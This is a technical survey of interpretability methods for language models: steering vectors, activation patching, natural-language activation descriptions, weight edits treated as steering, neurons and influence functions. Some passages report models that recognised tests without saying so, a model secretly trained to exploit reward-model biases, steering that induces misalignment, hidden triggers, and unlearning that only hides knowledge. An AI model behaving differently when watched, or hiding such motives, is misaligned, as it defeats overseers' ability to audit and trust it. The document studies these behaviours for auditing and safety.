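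Researchers should also change the setting while keeping the intended meaning. Tan and colleagues, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), found that models are easier to steer towards some answer positions and tokens than others. Reassigning the answer letters, as in the NormBank test, can expose this bias. Researchers can also apply the same vector at the same strength in two settings, as Kocielnik and colleagues did with their risk questionnaire and risky task. A description in words cannot replace these tests. *Dreaming Vectors* reports two vectors that received the same description, although only one of them steered.

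A further check is to compare a steering vector with features found by a different method. Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, broke down vectors from four steering methods into sparse autoencoder features, for 950 concepts at five layers of Gemma 2 2B. The feature for the intended concept was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, no better than chance. This is evidence against reading the vectors as those concepts, though the mismatch may be partly due to the features, whose labels are often unreliable.

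None of these tests can prove that a vector is unique, because some untested vector might pass them all. Proof requires assumptions about how the model organises its concepts. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, another version of Venkatesh and Kurapath's paper, discusses several, including that concepts vary independently and that only a few are active at once. *Identifiable Steering via Sparse Autoencoding of Multi-Concept Shifts*, by Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, builds on the assumption that few concepts are active, using pairs of texts that differ in several concepts. If the model's concepts overlap or depend on one another, as politeness and formality probably do, such a method can still return a single answer that may be wrong.

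## Tracing an output to a concept inside the model

To trace a particular answer to a concept, a researcher has to show that the concept was present in the hidden states when the model wrote the answer, and that the answer would have been different without it.

### Monitoring by projection

Measuring a concept's presence in a hidden state takes one dot product, which projects the state on the concept's direction, so a developer can do it for every token of every reply. Chen and colleagues proposed persona vectors partly for this purpose. A high projection on the sycophancy vector, for example, could flag a reply for closer inspection. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) converts projections on such vectors into scores for the Big Five personality traits, using the same 0 to 100 scale that a judge model would use to rate the replies.

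Persona vectors can also make probes more robust. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) finds the main directions along which a set of persona vectors varies, and trains probes only on projections onto those directions. These probes worked better on new datasets than probes trained on full hidden states, probably because they had fewer irrelevant cues to rely on. But when Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, applied the standard recipe for persona vectors to 53 traits in two open models, it failed for some of them, including "evil". They could still recover that trait with a vector from a fine-tuned version of the model, but a developer may not have such a version.

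Even a perfect correlation between projection and behaviour would not show that the concept caused the behaviour, because the prompt can cause both. Suppose a prompt that asks for flattery changes the hidden state from (0, 0) to (3, 3), and only the first number affects the reply. The projection on (0, 1) then predicts flattery perfectly, but setting it to zero does not change the reply. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of real models in which probes similarly picked up features that the token embeddings contained but the model did not use, and even recovered information accurately from randomised embeddings.

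### Copying a hidden state between two runs

Activation patching tests for a cause by giving the model a hidden state from a different input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in":

1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its hidden states.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt and record the scores for "Rome" and "Paris".
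3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but at one layer and token replace the hidden state with the one saved from the Louvre run. The later layers compute their results from the replacement.
4. Measure how the scores changed, then repeat for other layers and tokens.

Suppose "Rome" leads "Paris" by 4 points on the Colosseum prompt and trails by 4 on the Louvre prompt. If the patch leaves "Rome" trailing by 2, the copied state accounts for 6 of the 8 points, or 75% of the difference.

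The choice of prompts determines what the experiment tests. Copying states from "Il Colosseo è dentro" would show where the model represents the language of the prompt, since the landmark is the same in both prompts. Patching can't locate anything that both prompts share. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of asking which country Angela Merkel leads and which country Joe Biden leads. Patching between these prompts may show where the model identifies the politician, but not why the output is a country.

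A whole hidden state carries everything that differs between the two prompts. To test one concept with direction d of length 1, a researcher can copy only the projection:

h′ = h₁ + ((h₂ − h₁) · d)d

Here h₁ is the state in the run under test and h₂ is the state from the other run. With h₁ = (3, 4), h₂ = (4, 4.5) and d = (1, 0), the new state is (4, 4).

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) warns that copying along a direction found by training can have effects that copying the whole state doesn't. For example, a later token may give an earlier one only 1% of its attention. Making that share large requires changing the attention score by about ln(100) = 4.6, and a trained direction can produce that change even if the real difference between the prompts does not. If copying along one direction has a larger effect than copying the whole state, the training probably created part of the effect.

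### Sufficient causes and necessary ones

The direction of copying matters. Call the prompt that produces the behaviour clean and the other one corrupted. Copying a clean state into the corrupted run tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying a corrupted state into the clean run tests whether the clean state was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda show how far the two tests can disagree, using a behaviour that depends on two components, A and B:

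| The behaviour needs | Clean A copied into the corrupted run | Corrupted A copied into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | No change | Behaviour breaks |
| Either A or B | Behaviour returns | No change |

Someone who ran only one test could therefore miss a component that matters. In the first row of the table, A is part of the cause but can't restore the behaviour without B. This contradicts the conclusion in *PatchLens* (2026), which explains the technique to non-experts, that if a patch leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information is elsewhere.

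A sufficient state may also only contain the result of computation in earlier layers. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's examples, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in a later layer combines the two words to produce "Prize". Restoring the neuron's output is enough to bring back "Prize", because the neuron computed that output from clean inputs. The experiment would not reveal that "Prize" also depends on the head.

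Removing a direction from the hidden state also tests whether a concept is necessary for an output, and adding the direction tests whether it is sufficient. Removal underestimates a concept's effect when other components take over, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which they made up for about 70% of the loss. At that rate, a concept whose removal lowers a score by 3 may have been contributing 10. Removal can also overestimate the effect, because it sets the hidden state's projection onto the direction to zero, and if that value is unusual for the model, it can disrupt unrelated computations. Using a projection copied from a real run instead avoids most of this disruption. The best evidence that a concept caused an answer is that both tests succeed, although another direction might pass them too.

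### A gradient in place of thousands of runs

A conversation of 200 tokens produces 5,600 hidden states in Qwen2.5-7B, and patching each one takes a separate run. At the level of single neurons, *AtP* (2024) puts the number of candidates in the largest models at billions or more. Researchers therefore often use attribution patching, which estimates the change in the loss L from its gradient:

change in L ≈ (h₂ − h₁) · ∇L

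The gradient is evaluated at h₁. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) explains that two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every candidate at once.

The earlier toy model that chose between "yes" and "no" had the hidden state h₁ = (3, 4), a loss of 1.31 and the gradient (−0.73, 0.73). If the other run has h₂ = (4, 4.5), the difference is (1, 0.5), and the estimated change in loss is 1 × (−0.73) + 0.5 × 0.73 = −0.37. Replacing h₁ with h₂ changes the loss by −0.34, so the estimate is close. It fails for larger differences because the gradient changes along the way, and it can even give a loss below zero, which is impossible.

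Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add a correction for this curvature, ½(h₂ − h₁)ᵀH(h₂ − h₁), where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. They also divide the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate to get a reliability score. Near zero, the estimate is trustworthy; near 1, even its sign may be wrong. In the toy model, this gives:

| State copied in, h₂ | True change in loss | Shortcut | With correction | Reliability score |
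|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4.5) | −0.34 | −0.37 | −0.34 | 0.07 |
| (8, 4.5) | −1.28 | −3.29 | −1.30 | 0.61 |
| (11, 4) | −1.31 | −5.85 | +0.44 | 1.08 |

In the last row, the correction overshoots so far that it predicts an increase. Zhang and Wang handle such cases by splitting the change into several small steps and correcting each one. On Llama 3.1 8B, five steps reduced the error by up to 82%. They also found that most of the error comes from how later layers respond to the patch. An earlier method that corrected only for the curvature of the patched component gave errors of over 750%, worse than no correction.

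The shortcut can also miss a cause. Copying (3, 4) into a run with the state (11, 4) raises the loss by 1.31, but the estimate is only 0.007, because the model is so confident at (11, 4) that the gradient almost vanishes. The reliability score of 4.0 would at least flag the problem. Since errors tend to be concentrated in a few places, a few exact patches can fix many of them. In tests on GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) traced 80% of the error to four components. The shortcut is best used to choose candidates for exact patching, and causal claims should be based on the exact results.

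### Translating a hidden state into words

Patching can only test a contrast that someone has thought of. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method at Anthropic that needs no hypothesis in advance. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modules, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbaliser receives a hidden state in place of one token's embedding and writes a description of it. The activation reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one under study, reads the description and tries to recover the hidden state. Training minimises the squared distance between the two:

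loss = ‖h − reconstructor(verbaliser(h))‖²

The researchers first scale every hidden state to length 1. If a scaled hidden state is h = (0.6, 0.8) and its reconstruction is (0.8, 0.6), the loss is (0.6 − 0.8)² + (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.08. They report the share of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the average loss to the average squared distance of hidden states from their mean. If those averages are 0.08 and 0.4, the share is 1 − 0.08/0.4 = 80%.

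Without initial training, the verbaliser writes nonsense, so the team first trained both modules on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote when asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each text. After this training, the reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variance. Reinforcement learning raised the figure to 60–80% by rewarding the verbaliser for descriptions that led to good reconstructions. The loss doesn't require descriptions to be true or even readable, so their plausible style, which comes partly from the summaries, is weak evidence that they are true.

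Editing a description and steering with the result gives better evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description suggested that the model was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's hidden state. This worked about half the time, but the word "mouse" in the edited description might simply have made "mouse" more likely in the output.

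A second experiment avoids that problem. A system prompt rewarded even numbers, and Opus 4.6 usually gave one even though the user had asked for an odd number. Replacing "reward" with "penalty" in the descriptions produced a vector that made odd answers more common than a random vector did. The edit didn't mention odd or even numbers, so the description had probably captured something upstream of the answer. However, the original behaviour was sensitive to small changes in the prompt, and the team could not reproduce it through the public version of the model. *VERS* (2026) has since built steering directions from edited descriptions for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

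### What the audits found

Anthropic used NLAs to examine Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions of its hidden states mentioned the target language long before the model wrote in it, as if the model had inferred that the user was not a native English speaker. In one case, the only obvious cue was the word "vodka", but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". They suspected faulty training data and later found examples with translated prompts and untranslated answers. This is a rare case in which reading hidden states led to a likely source in the training data, though proving that these examples caused the behaviour would require retraining without them.

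NLAs also detected signs that the model had recognised a test without mentioning it. These signs appeared in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced suspicion. Nobody can check these readings directly, so the researchers tested them indirectly. Making test prompts more realistic lowered the rate of these signs or left it the same, and steering the model towards or away from the idea of a test changed the rate as expected. The rates are therefore useful for comparing evaluations, but not for estimating how often the model recognised a test.

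In another experiment, an AI agent had to work out why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 misbehaved. The researchers had secretly trained it to exploit the supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score replies during training. According to the website Noqta, agents with an NLA found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of cases, compared with under 3% for the baselines. They did not need access to the training data. But the verbaliser started as a copy of the misbehaving model, so it may have drawn on knowledge in its own weights as well as on the hidden state it was given.

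False claims are the most serious known error. A description may name a king who doesn't appear in a text about Korean history, and such mistakes did not become less common with training. Claims were more likely to be true if they were about general themes rather than specific details, or if they recurred at neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check only statements about the input, so the error rate for statements about the model's reasoning is unknown. Describing each hidden state also takes about 500 tokens, which makes it impractical to cover a transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens. NLAs are good for suggesting causes, which patching or steering can then test.

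### Texts that activate a direction

A description of a direction in words is hard to check, but anyone can run a model on a text and measure its hidden states. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (November 2026), De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues therefore trained a language model to take a direction v and write a text that strongly activates it. The text's score is the highest cosine similarity between v and the hidden state at any of its tokens, measured in the frozen model under study, Qwen3.6-27B. Reinforcement learning favours texts with high scores, so no human or judge model has to label anything.

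For hidden states from new documents, one generated text reached an average cosine similarity of 0.80, after subtracting the average hidden state from both vectors being compared. The best match in a collection of 10 million tokens reached 0.60. The team then tested whether the texts could be used to identify what a steering vector stands for. They gave a judge model eight texts from each method and asked it to pick the right concept out of ten. The table covers 334 concepts from AxBench, with difference-in-means vectors, and 119 behaviours, with vectors from BiPO, the training method that compares steered and ordinary replies.

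| Source of the texts | AxBench concepts identified | Behaviours identified |
|---|---|---|
| Texts written to activate the vector | 96% | 84% |
| NLA descriptions | 93% | 86% |
| J-lens | 85% | 71% |
| Search through existing text | 61% | 51% |
| Replies steered with the vector | 86% | 87% |

On AxBench, the generated texts revealed the intended concept more often than the steered replies did. It can therefore be easier to tell what activates a vector than what adding it does, and neither reliably predicts the other.

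A high score shows that a text activates the direction, but not that the direction affected some other output. The texts can also represent a direction too narrowly. Feature descriptions based on them matched 38% of the new passages that activated the feature, compared with 71% for descriptions based on existing text. For about 11% of sparse autoencoder features, the method typically failed to activate the feature in eight attempts. It worked least well on features that depend on position, such as those for lists and tables.

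In another test, the researchers told the model either to concentrate on a topic or only to mention it, then read its hidden states while it processed an unrelated sentence. The generated texts named the topic in 57% of cases after the instruction to mention it, but in only 24% after the instruction to concentrate on it. De Schamphelaere and colleagues suggest that the method may pick up what the prompt makes prominent rather than what the model is aiming at, which would make it a poor guide to why the model gave an answer.

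### Concepts built into the model

All these methods study a model that nobody designed to be explained. In August 2026, Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs presented Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion weights that sends every prediction through a layer of concepts. It is a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens in blocks instead of writing strictly from left to right. Before the final matrix, the model rewrites its hidden state as a sum:

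h = k + u + ε

The vector k combines the directions of known concepts, each multiplied by how active it is. The known concepts come from a library of 33,732, whose labels a language model wrote. The vector u does the same for concepts that the model learned without labels, and ε is whatever remains. If w is the final matrix's vector for a token, the token's score is

score = k · w + u · w + ε · w

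Suppose a cooking concept has the direction (2, 1) and an activity of 0.5, so that k = (1, 0.5). Let u = (0.5, 1), ε = (0.5, −0.5) and w = (2, 1). The dot products of k, u and ε with w give contributions of 2.5, 2 and 0.5, which add up to 5, the score for the full hidden state (2, 1). Known and unknown concepts together supply 90% of the score. For Steerling-8B, the average share was 87.6%, calculated from the absolute values of the three contributions so that positive and negative ones can't cancel.

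The decomposition is exact, so removing the cooking concept from the sum lowers this token's score by 2.5. This requires no estimate or search for a direction. But the 87.6% includes the unlabelled concepts, which a person can't read without further work. A labelled concept may also encode information its label doesn't cover. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The sum shows that the cooking concept raised a score at the last step, but not why the earlier layers activated it.

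Even directions that the model uses by design did not steer it well without further training. When the researchers added concept directions to the hidden states of earlier layers after the main stage of training, about a third of the concepts, mostly rare ones, never became active at any strength. The researchers then trained the model to respond to such additions, which made the concept more present and improved the quality of the text.

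The concept layer's effect on performance is harder to determine. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, ahead of Llama 2 7B at 48.2% and DeepSeek 7B at 49.3%, but behind Llama 3 8B at 60.0% and OLMo 2 7B at 67.3%. These averages don't isolate the effect of the concepts, because all the other models had at least twice as much training compute, and OLMo 2 and Llama 3 had far more than Llama 2. Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the concept layer and found a small penalty that did not grow with scale. That trend is uncertain because the concept layer took up 89% of the weights in the smallest models, compared with 4% in Steerling-8B. Removing ε would have made concepts account for the whole score, but Madsen and colleagues kept it because the model performed noticeably worse without it.

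## Weight changes seen as hidden-state changes

Many weight changes have exactly the same effect as some form of steering. Fine-tuning and steering therefore overlap as ways to control a model, and searching the weights for the cause of its behaviour overlaps with searching the hidden states.

### Turning a weight change into a push

The attention and feed-forward parts of a layer each end with a matrix W, which multiplies a vector x and adds the result to the residual stream. The simplest change to W is to add a rank-one matrix uwᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of u times the j-th number of w. The output becomes

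(W + uwᵀ)x = Wx + u(w · x)

The extra term pushes the hidden state along the fixed direction u with strength w · x, which depends on the input. Suppose u = (1, 0) and w = (0.5, 0.5). For the input (3, 1), w · x = 2, so the hidden state gains (2, 0). For (1, −1), w · x = 0, so the hidden state doesn't change. This is steering with u as the steering vector and a strength that varies from token to token.

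Constant steering instead corresponds to a change in the bias, a fixed vector that some layers add to their output. Adding αv to the bias shifts the hidden state at every token by αv, exactly as a steering vector does.

LoRA's correction to a matrix is a sum of rank-one terms, u₁w₁ᵀ + u₂w₂ᵀ + …, with as many terms as its rank. The rank of 32 that Vetter and colleagues used on the medical data therefore allows up to 32 pushes per matrix, each with its own direction and strength. Unrestricted fine-tuning of a 3,584 by 3,584 matrix allows up to 3,584. Combined, these can reach any point in the space, so listing their directions would explain very little.

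Ordinary training also works through such pushes. For one token, the gradient of the loss with respect to W is gxᵀ, where x is the input to W and g is the gradient with respect to the output Wx. A training step on that token therefore adds a push along −g, and the strength of the push on a later input depends on the dot product of that input with x. In the toy model that chose between "yes" and "no", the weight gradient (−2.19, −2.92) was −0.73 times the hidden state (3, 4). Subtracting this gradient from the weights raises the score for "yes" by 18.25 when the hidden state is (3, 4), but doesn't change the score when the hidden state is (4, −3), which is perpendicular to (3, 4).

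### Where the equivalence ends

The push goes directly into the residual stream only if W is the last matrix of its part. A change to an earlier matrix in a feed-forward network must first pass through a function such as max(0, x). A push of −2 then lowers the output from 3 to 1 if the original value was 3, but only from 1 to 0 if it was 1, and has no effect if it was −1. The change that reaches the residual stream can therefore point in a different direction for every input. The same is true of changes to the matrices that determine how much attention a token pays to earlier ones, because they alter what information the layer brings in. LoRA is often applied to these matrices too, and its pushes there have fixed directions only inside the layer.

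Changing W also can't reproduce some forms of steering. The same matrix applies to every token, so changing it can't restrict the push to the tokens of the reply. It also can't rotate a hidden state by a set angle while keeping its length, or switch off a push below some threshold.

Even when a weight change is exactly equivalent to a hidden-state change, the equivalence describes only what the change does, not where it came from. Two very different training sets could produce the same u and w, and no steering experiment could show which one was used.

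### GPT-6 Astra's edit of Qwen

A dispute in November 2026 about one edit depended on this equivalence. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics without using gradients. The small Qwen model often gets stuck repeating itself. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, 93% of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens.

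Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, explains how the edit works. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version of it. It ran the model on all eight and took the difference in means at one layer, scaled to length 1, as the loop direction u. It then changed the last matrix of the feed-forward network in layers 15 and 19. The output of such a matrix is a weighted sum of its columns, so a column c that points partly along u pushes the model towards looping whenever its weight in the sum is positive. Astra replaced each chosen column with

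c − α(u · c)u

If the loop direction is u = (1, 0) and a column is c = (0.5, 2), α = 1 changes the column to (0, 2), which removes its component along u. Astra's final choice of α = 6 gives (−2.5, 2), which reverses that component and makes it five times as large. Every column changes by a multiple of u, so the edit to a layer has the form uwᵀ.

On practice problems, editing every column with α = 1 raised accuracy from about 9% to 33%, and α = 3 raised it to 48%. Using a random direction gave 12.5%. Editing only the 64 columns per layer that wrote most strongly along u on looping text, with α = 6, gave 55%. These columns contain 131,072 weights, 0.016% of the model. *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* (Franzen, 2026) reports final accuracies of 48.1% on MATH-500, up from 7.9%, and 67.1% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, up from 13.8%. The share of MATH-500 answers that hit the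 token limit fell to 33.1%.

### Native weight editing or steering

Takehi and colleagues call this "natively" editing weights. In their account, Astra reasons about what each part of a network computes and changes the weights accordingly, and they expect language models to take over much of the work that training algorithms do now. ZhiW and three co-authors at UC San Diego reply that the edit is a special case of input-dependent steering, and that Astra acted like a clever researcher applying known techniques to synthetic data. They then improved the edit by keeping u fixed and training w, the "sensing vector" that determines how strongly to steer at each token.

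The algebra proves that the edit is steering, but the edit also changes the weights, so the algebra alone can't decide between the two accounts. How Astra found the edit is more informative. Astra got u from hidden states on contrasting texts, which is the standard way to make a steering vector and doesn't require reading the weights. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, points out that Astra worked on Qwen through Python programs and could run the model on up to 50 batches of problems. It worked from raw weights alone only on networks with 17,000 to 172,000 weights. On Qwen, Astra did use the weights to choose the columns, which took about 8 hours, compared with 15 minutes for u. For the Qwen result, ZhiW's reading is better supported.

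Barry replaced the 8-hour search with a standard optimisation problem, which is to find the w with the smallest total size that pushes looping tokens away from u by at least a set amount and hardly moves productive ones. Solving it takes a couple of runs of about a minute each and needs only eight columns per layer. Barry's table also includes a version in which u comes from Qwen's own outputs, which a simple repetition detector sorted. IFEval measures how well a model follows instructions.

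| Version of Qwen3.5-0.8B | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.0% | 14.1% | 22.9% | 0 |
| Astra's edit | 50.9% | 68.2% | 61.9% | 130,188 |
| Barry's w, Astra's u | 51.7% | 69.6% | 59.7% | 16,291 |
| Barry's w, u from Qwen's outputs | 47.8% | 65.4% | 60.4% | 16,271 |

The last two rows differ by only a few points, although ZhiW found Astra's synthetic texts to be a much better source of u than Qwen's outputs. A well-chosen w may partly make up for a poorer direction.

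Takehi and colleagues acknowledge that all these edits remove an obstacle and add no mathematical ability. Maier's *Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports that when Astra tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, accuracy went from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. Maier also notes that each budget was tried only once and that the results were uneven. With 25 runs of the model instead of 50, Astra's edit reached only 14.1% on MATH-500. Changing the settings may do almost as well as changing the weights. Radar Digital's *GPT-6 Astra fixes Qwen flaw without retraining at MIT* (2026) reports that Carlos Toledo got 44% from the original model by turning off its reasoning mode and using the manufacturer's recommended settings. The conditions differed too much for a direct comparison, but the starting score of 7.9% clearly understates what the model could already do.

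### Constant steering hidden in the weights

Gradient descent can fix the same loops in a different way. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, fine-tuned only the 140 to 139,750 weights with the largest gradients, using the model's own correct answers. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 15.4% to between 39.0% and 45.5% after at most nine minutes of training on one GPU. Training 1,398 randomly chosen weights gave an accuracy of 16.3%.

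The largest gradients were concentrated on one input number in each of the first three layers, the one that varied least from token to token. If such a number is always about 5, adding (0.2, 0) to the weight column it multiplies adds about (1, 0) to the output at every token. Qwen3.5 has no bias terms, but training had in effect created them from ordinary weights. Syed confirmed this by adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model, which then matched the accuracy of a model edited only in the weights those inputs multiply.

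Syed reproduced Astra's edit and tested it under the conditions Takehi and colleagues used, which allowed 32,768 tokens. It scored 52.1%, compared with about 46% for Syed's own full-strength edits. With 4,096 tokens allowed, Syed's edit scored 39.5% and Astra's 6.7%. Combining Astra's edit with a half-strength version of Syed's gave 62.2% at the longer limit and used half as many tokens, so the input-dependent push and the constant one seem to prevent loops in different ways.

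### Vectors taken from fine-tuning

Astra and Syed edited few enough weights that they could write down the resulting change to the hidden states. Fine-tuning usually changes many weight matrices, but researchers can still measure the combined effect on the hidden states and test how much of the new behaviour it explains.

Emergent misalignment is a hard test of whether a hidden-state change can reproduce the effect of a weight change, because fine-tuning on one narrow topic makes the model behave badly on many others. If the fine-tuning had taught the model thousands of separate responses, a single vector should not be able to reproduce them.

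Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code with LoRA. They then gave the original and the fine-tuned model the same 6,000 coding requests and subtracted the original's hidden states from the other's, token by token. Averaging over the tokens of each request, then over all requests, gave one vector per layer:

v = average of (h after fine-tuning − h before fine-tuning)

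The team added 3v to the hidden states of the original model, throughout the prompt and for the first few tokens of the reply. They tested it on two sets of harmful requests covering 16 categories, from malware to financial advice, and counted replies that a judge model rated both harmful and coherent. The original model gave almost no such replies. The steered model gave them in all 16 categories, and at a higher overall rate than the fine-tuned model on both sets. Its harmful replies also contained less irrelevant code. Vectors from fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports had a similar effect.

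A constant shift in the hidden states can therefore reproduce much of the effect of the weight changes. It did more harm than the fine-tuning, but this is less surprising given that a strength of 3 triples the average shift that fine-tuning caused. Misalignment rose with strength up to a point, then fell as the text became incoherent. The effect also appeared in several other open models, but its severity varied a lot with model size and layer.

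The test also measures a narrower behaviour than the medical experiment, in which the model gave harmful answers to innocent questions. Here the user asks for harm and the model complies, so a vector that only weakened refusal would score highly. Cao and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which even random vectors increased compliance with harmful requests. That study found that steering effects could stay within one domain, whereas Dunefsky and Cohan found in the same year that vectors for writing vulnerable code also produced harmful answers to unrelated open-ended questions. Dunefsky and Cohan's result is the better evidence that a single direction can produce the broader misalignment.

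### Neurons as vectors stored in the weights

In these experiments, researchers understood a weight change by turning it into a direction in the hidden states. This fits the view of Li and colleagues that individual weights have no interpretable connection to what a model knows. Goodfire (2026) wrote in May that researchers had made little progress in understanding how parameters perform their computations, compared with what they knew about hidden states. Several results from November suggest that weights are easier to interpret than these two accounts imply, if researchers group them into neurons.

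A neuron is one unit in the middle of a feed-forward network. It computes a single number a, called its activation, from its input. The network's last matrix stores one column c for the neuron, which adds ac to the residual stream. The column is the same for every input, so if c = (1, 2), an activation of 3 adds (3, 6) and an activation of −1 adds (−1, −2). Astra edited columns of this kind. A neuron resembles the rank-one push u(w · x), with c in place of u, but its strength passes through a nonlinear function, which can keep it near zero on most text.

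Researchers had mostly given up on interpreting individual neurons because many of them respond to several unrelated inputs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what neurons add to the hidden state. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for a password-cracking program and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its output in both cases is "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

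Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026) that most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have either one role or one that matters far more than the rest. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's expert networks on every run raised the loss by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, a judge model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate it. However, the comparison passages were random, and distinguishing between passages on the same subject would be a harder test. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main role, counting positive and negative activations separately. That figure comes from preliminary audits and depends on how many weak activations one counts.

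These columns also work as steering vectors. The *Neuron Persona Library* pushed each of the 442,368 neurons of Qwen3-8B up and then down, one at a time, and asked the model who it was. About 4% of the replies (34,220 of 884,736) described the model as something other than an AI, in one case a smallpox virus. The pushes were very large, starting at 125% of the usual length of the hidden state. The results show that a stored column can change how the model describes itself, but they are poor evidence of what the neuron does in normal use.

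Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons on practical safety tasks. They chose the neurons with a Claude agent or a simple similarity search, based on the passages that activated them most, automatic descriptions and J-lens readings of their outputs. The neurons detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but classifiers trained on labelled examples usually did better than the neurons. Steering with the neurons' columns worked about as well as trained methods and required no training or labels.

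To audit fine-tuned models, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron with the same neuron in the original model. They tested models that had acquired a hidden trigger, emergent misalignment, or a trait passed on through seemingly unrelated data. The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour, and the fine-tuning had largely reused functions the neurons already had. Weights have an advantage over hidden states here, because an auditor can compare them without knowing which prompt triggers the behaviour. Vectors such as those of Cao and colleagues depend on the prompts used to collect them, and might miss a change that only a rare trigger activates.

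The same comparison exposed a weakness in unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous facts about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the facts through a mechanism similar to a hidden trigger, instead of removing them. Testing only the models' answers could therefore wrongly suggest that the knowledge was gone.

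Researchers still need hidden states to study neurons. They choose and describe neurons by running the model on text, and the J-lens itself comes from measurements of how hidden states affect one another. They also can't tell which examples changed a neuron just from seeing that it changed during fine-tuning.

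## Tracing behaviour to training data through the weights

A direct way to trace a behaviour to the training data is to work out how each example changed the weights and how much that change affected the behaviour. The ideal test is leave-one-out retraining, but most weight-based methods use gradients to predict its result.

### Influence functions

Hampel developed the influence function in statistics in 1974, and Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. Training looks for the weights θ that minimise J, the average loss over N examples. At the minimum, the gradient of J is zero. Suppose one example, with loss L, now counts for slightly more, so that training minimises J + εL. At the new minimum,

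∇J + ε∇L = 0

As ε rises from zero, the weights have to move until the change in ∇J cancels the new term. The Hessian, H, is the table that lists how fast each entry of ∇J changes as each weight increases. Multiplying H by the movement of the weights gives the change in ∇J, so the movement must be −εH⁻¹∇L. If φ is a number that measures the behaviour, such as the loss on a harmful answer, its gradient converts this movement into a change in the behaviour. Per unit of ε, that change is

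influence = −∇φᵀH⁻¹∇L

Removing an example takes away its share of the average, so ε = −1/N.

The Hessian describes how sharply the loss curves. Removing one training example barely moves the weights if the loss rises steeply on both sides of the minimum, but can move them a long way if the loss is almost flat there.

In the simplest case, the model has a single weight θ, fitted to the data 1, 2 and 9 with the loss ½(θ − x)² for each. The best θ is the mean, 4. The gradient for the example 9 is 4 − 9 = −5, and the Hessian is 1, so θ moves by 5 per unit of ε. Removing the 9 corresponds to ε = −1/3, so the formula predicts that θ moves by −1.67, from 4 to 2.33. It actually moves to 1.5, the mean of 1 and 2.

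The prediction falls short because the formula uses the curvature of the full dataset, but removing the 9 also removes a third of that curvature. For a mean, the formula predicts (N − 1)/N of the true shift when one example is removed, which is 67% with three examples and 99% with a hundred. The gap is large again when a large share of the data is removed at once. If half the data is removed, the formula predicts only half the true shift, however big the dataset.

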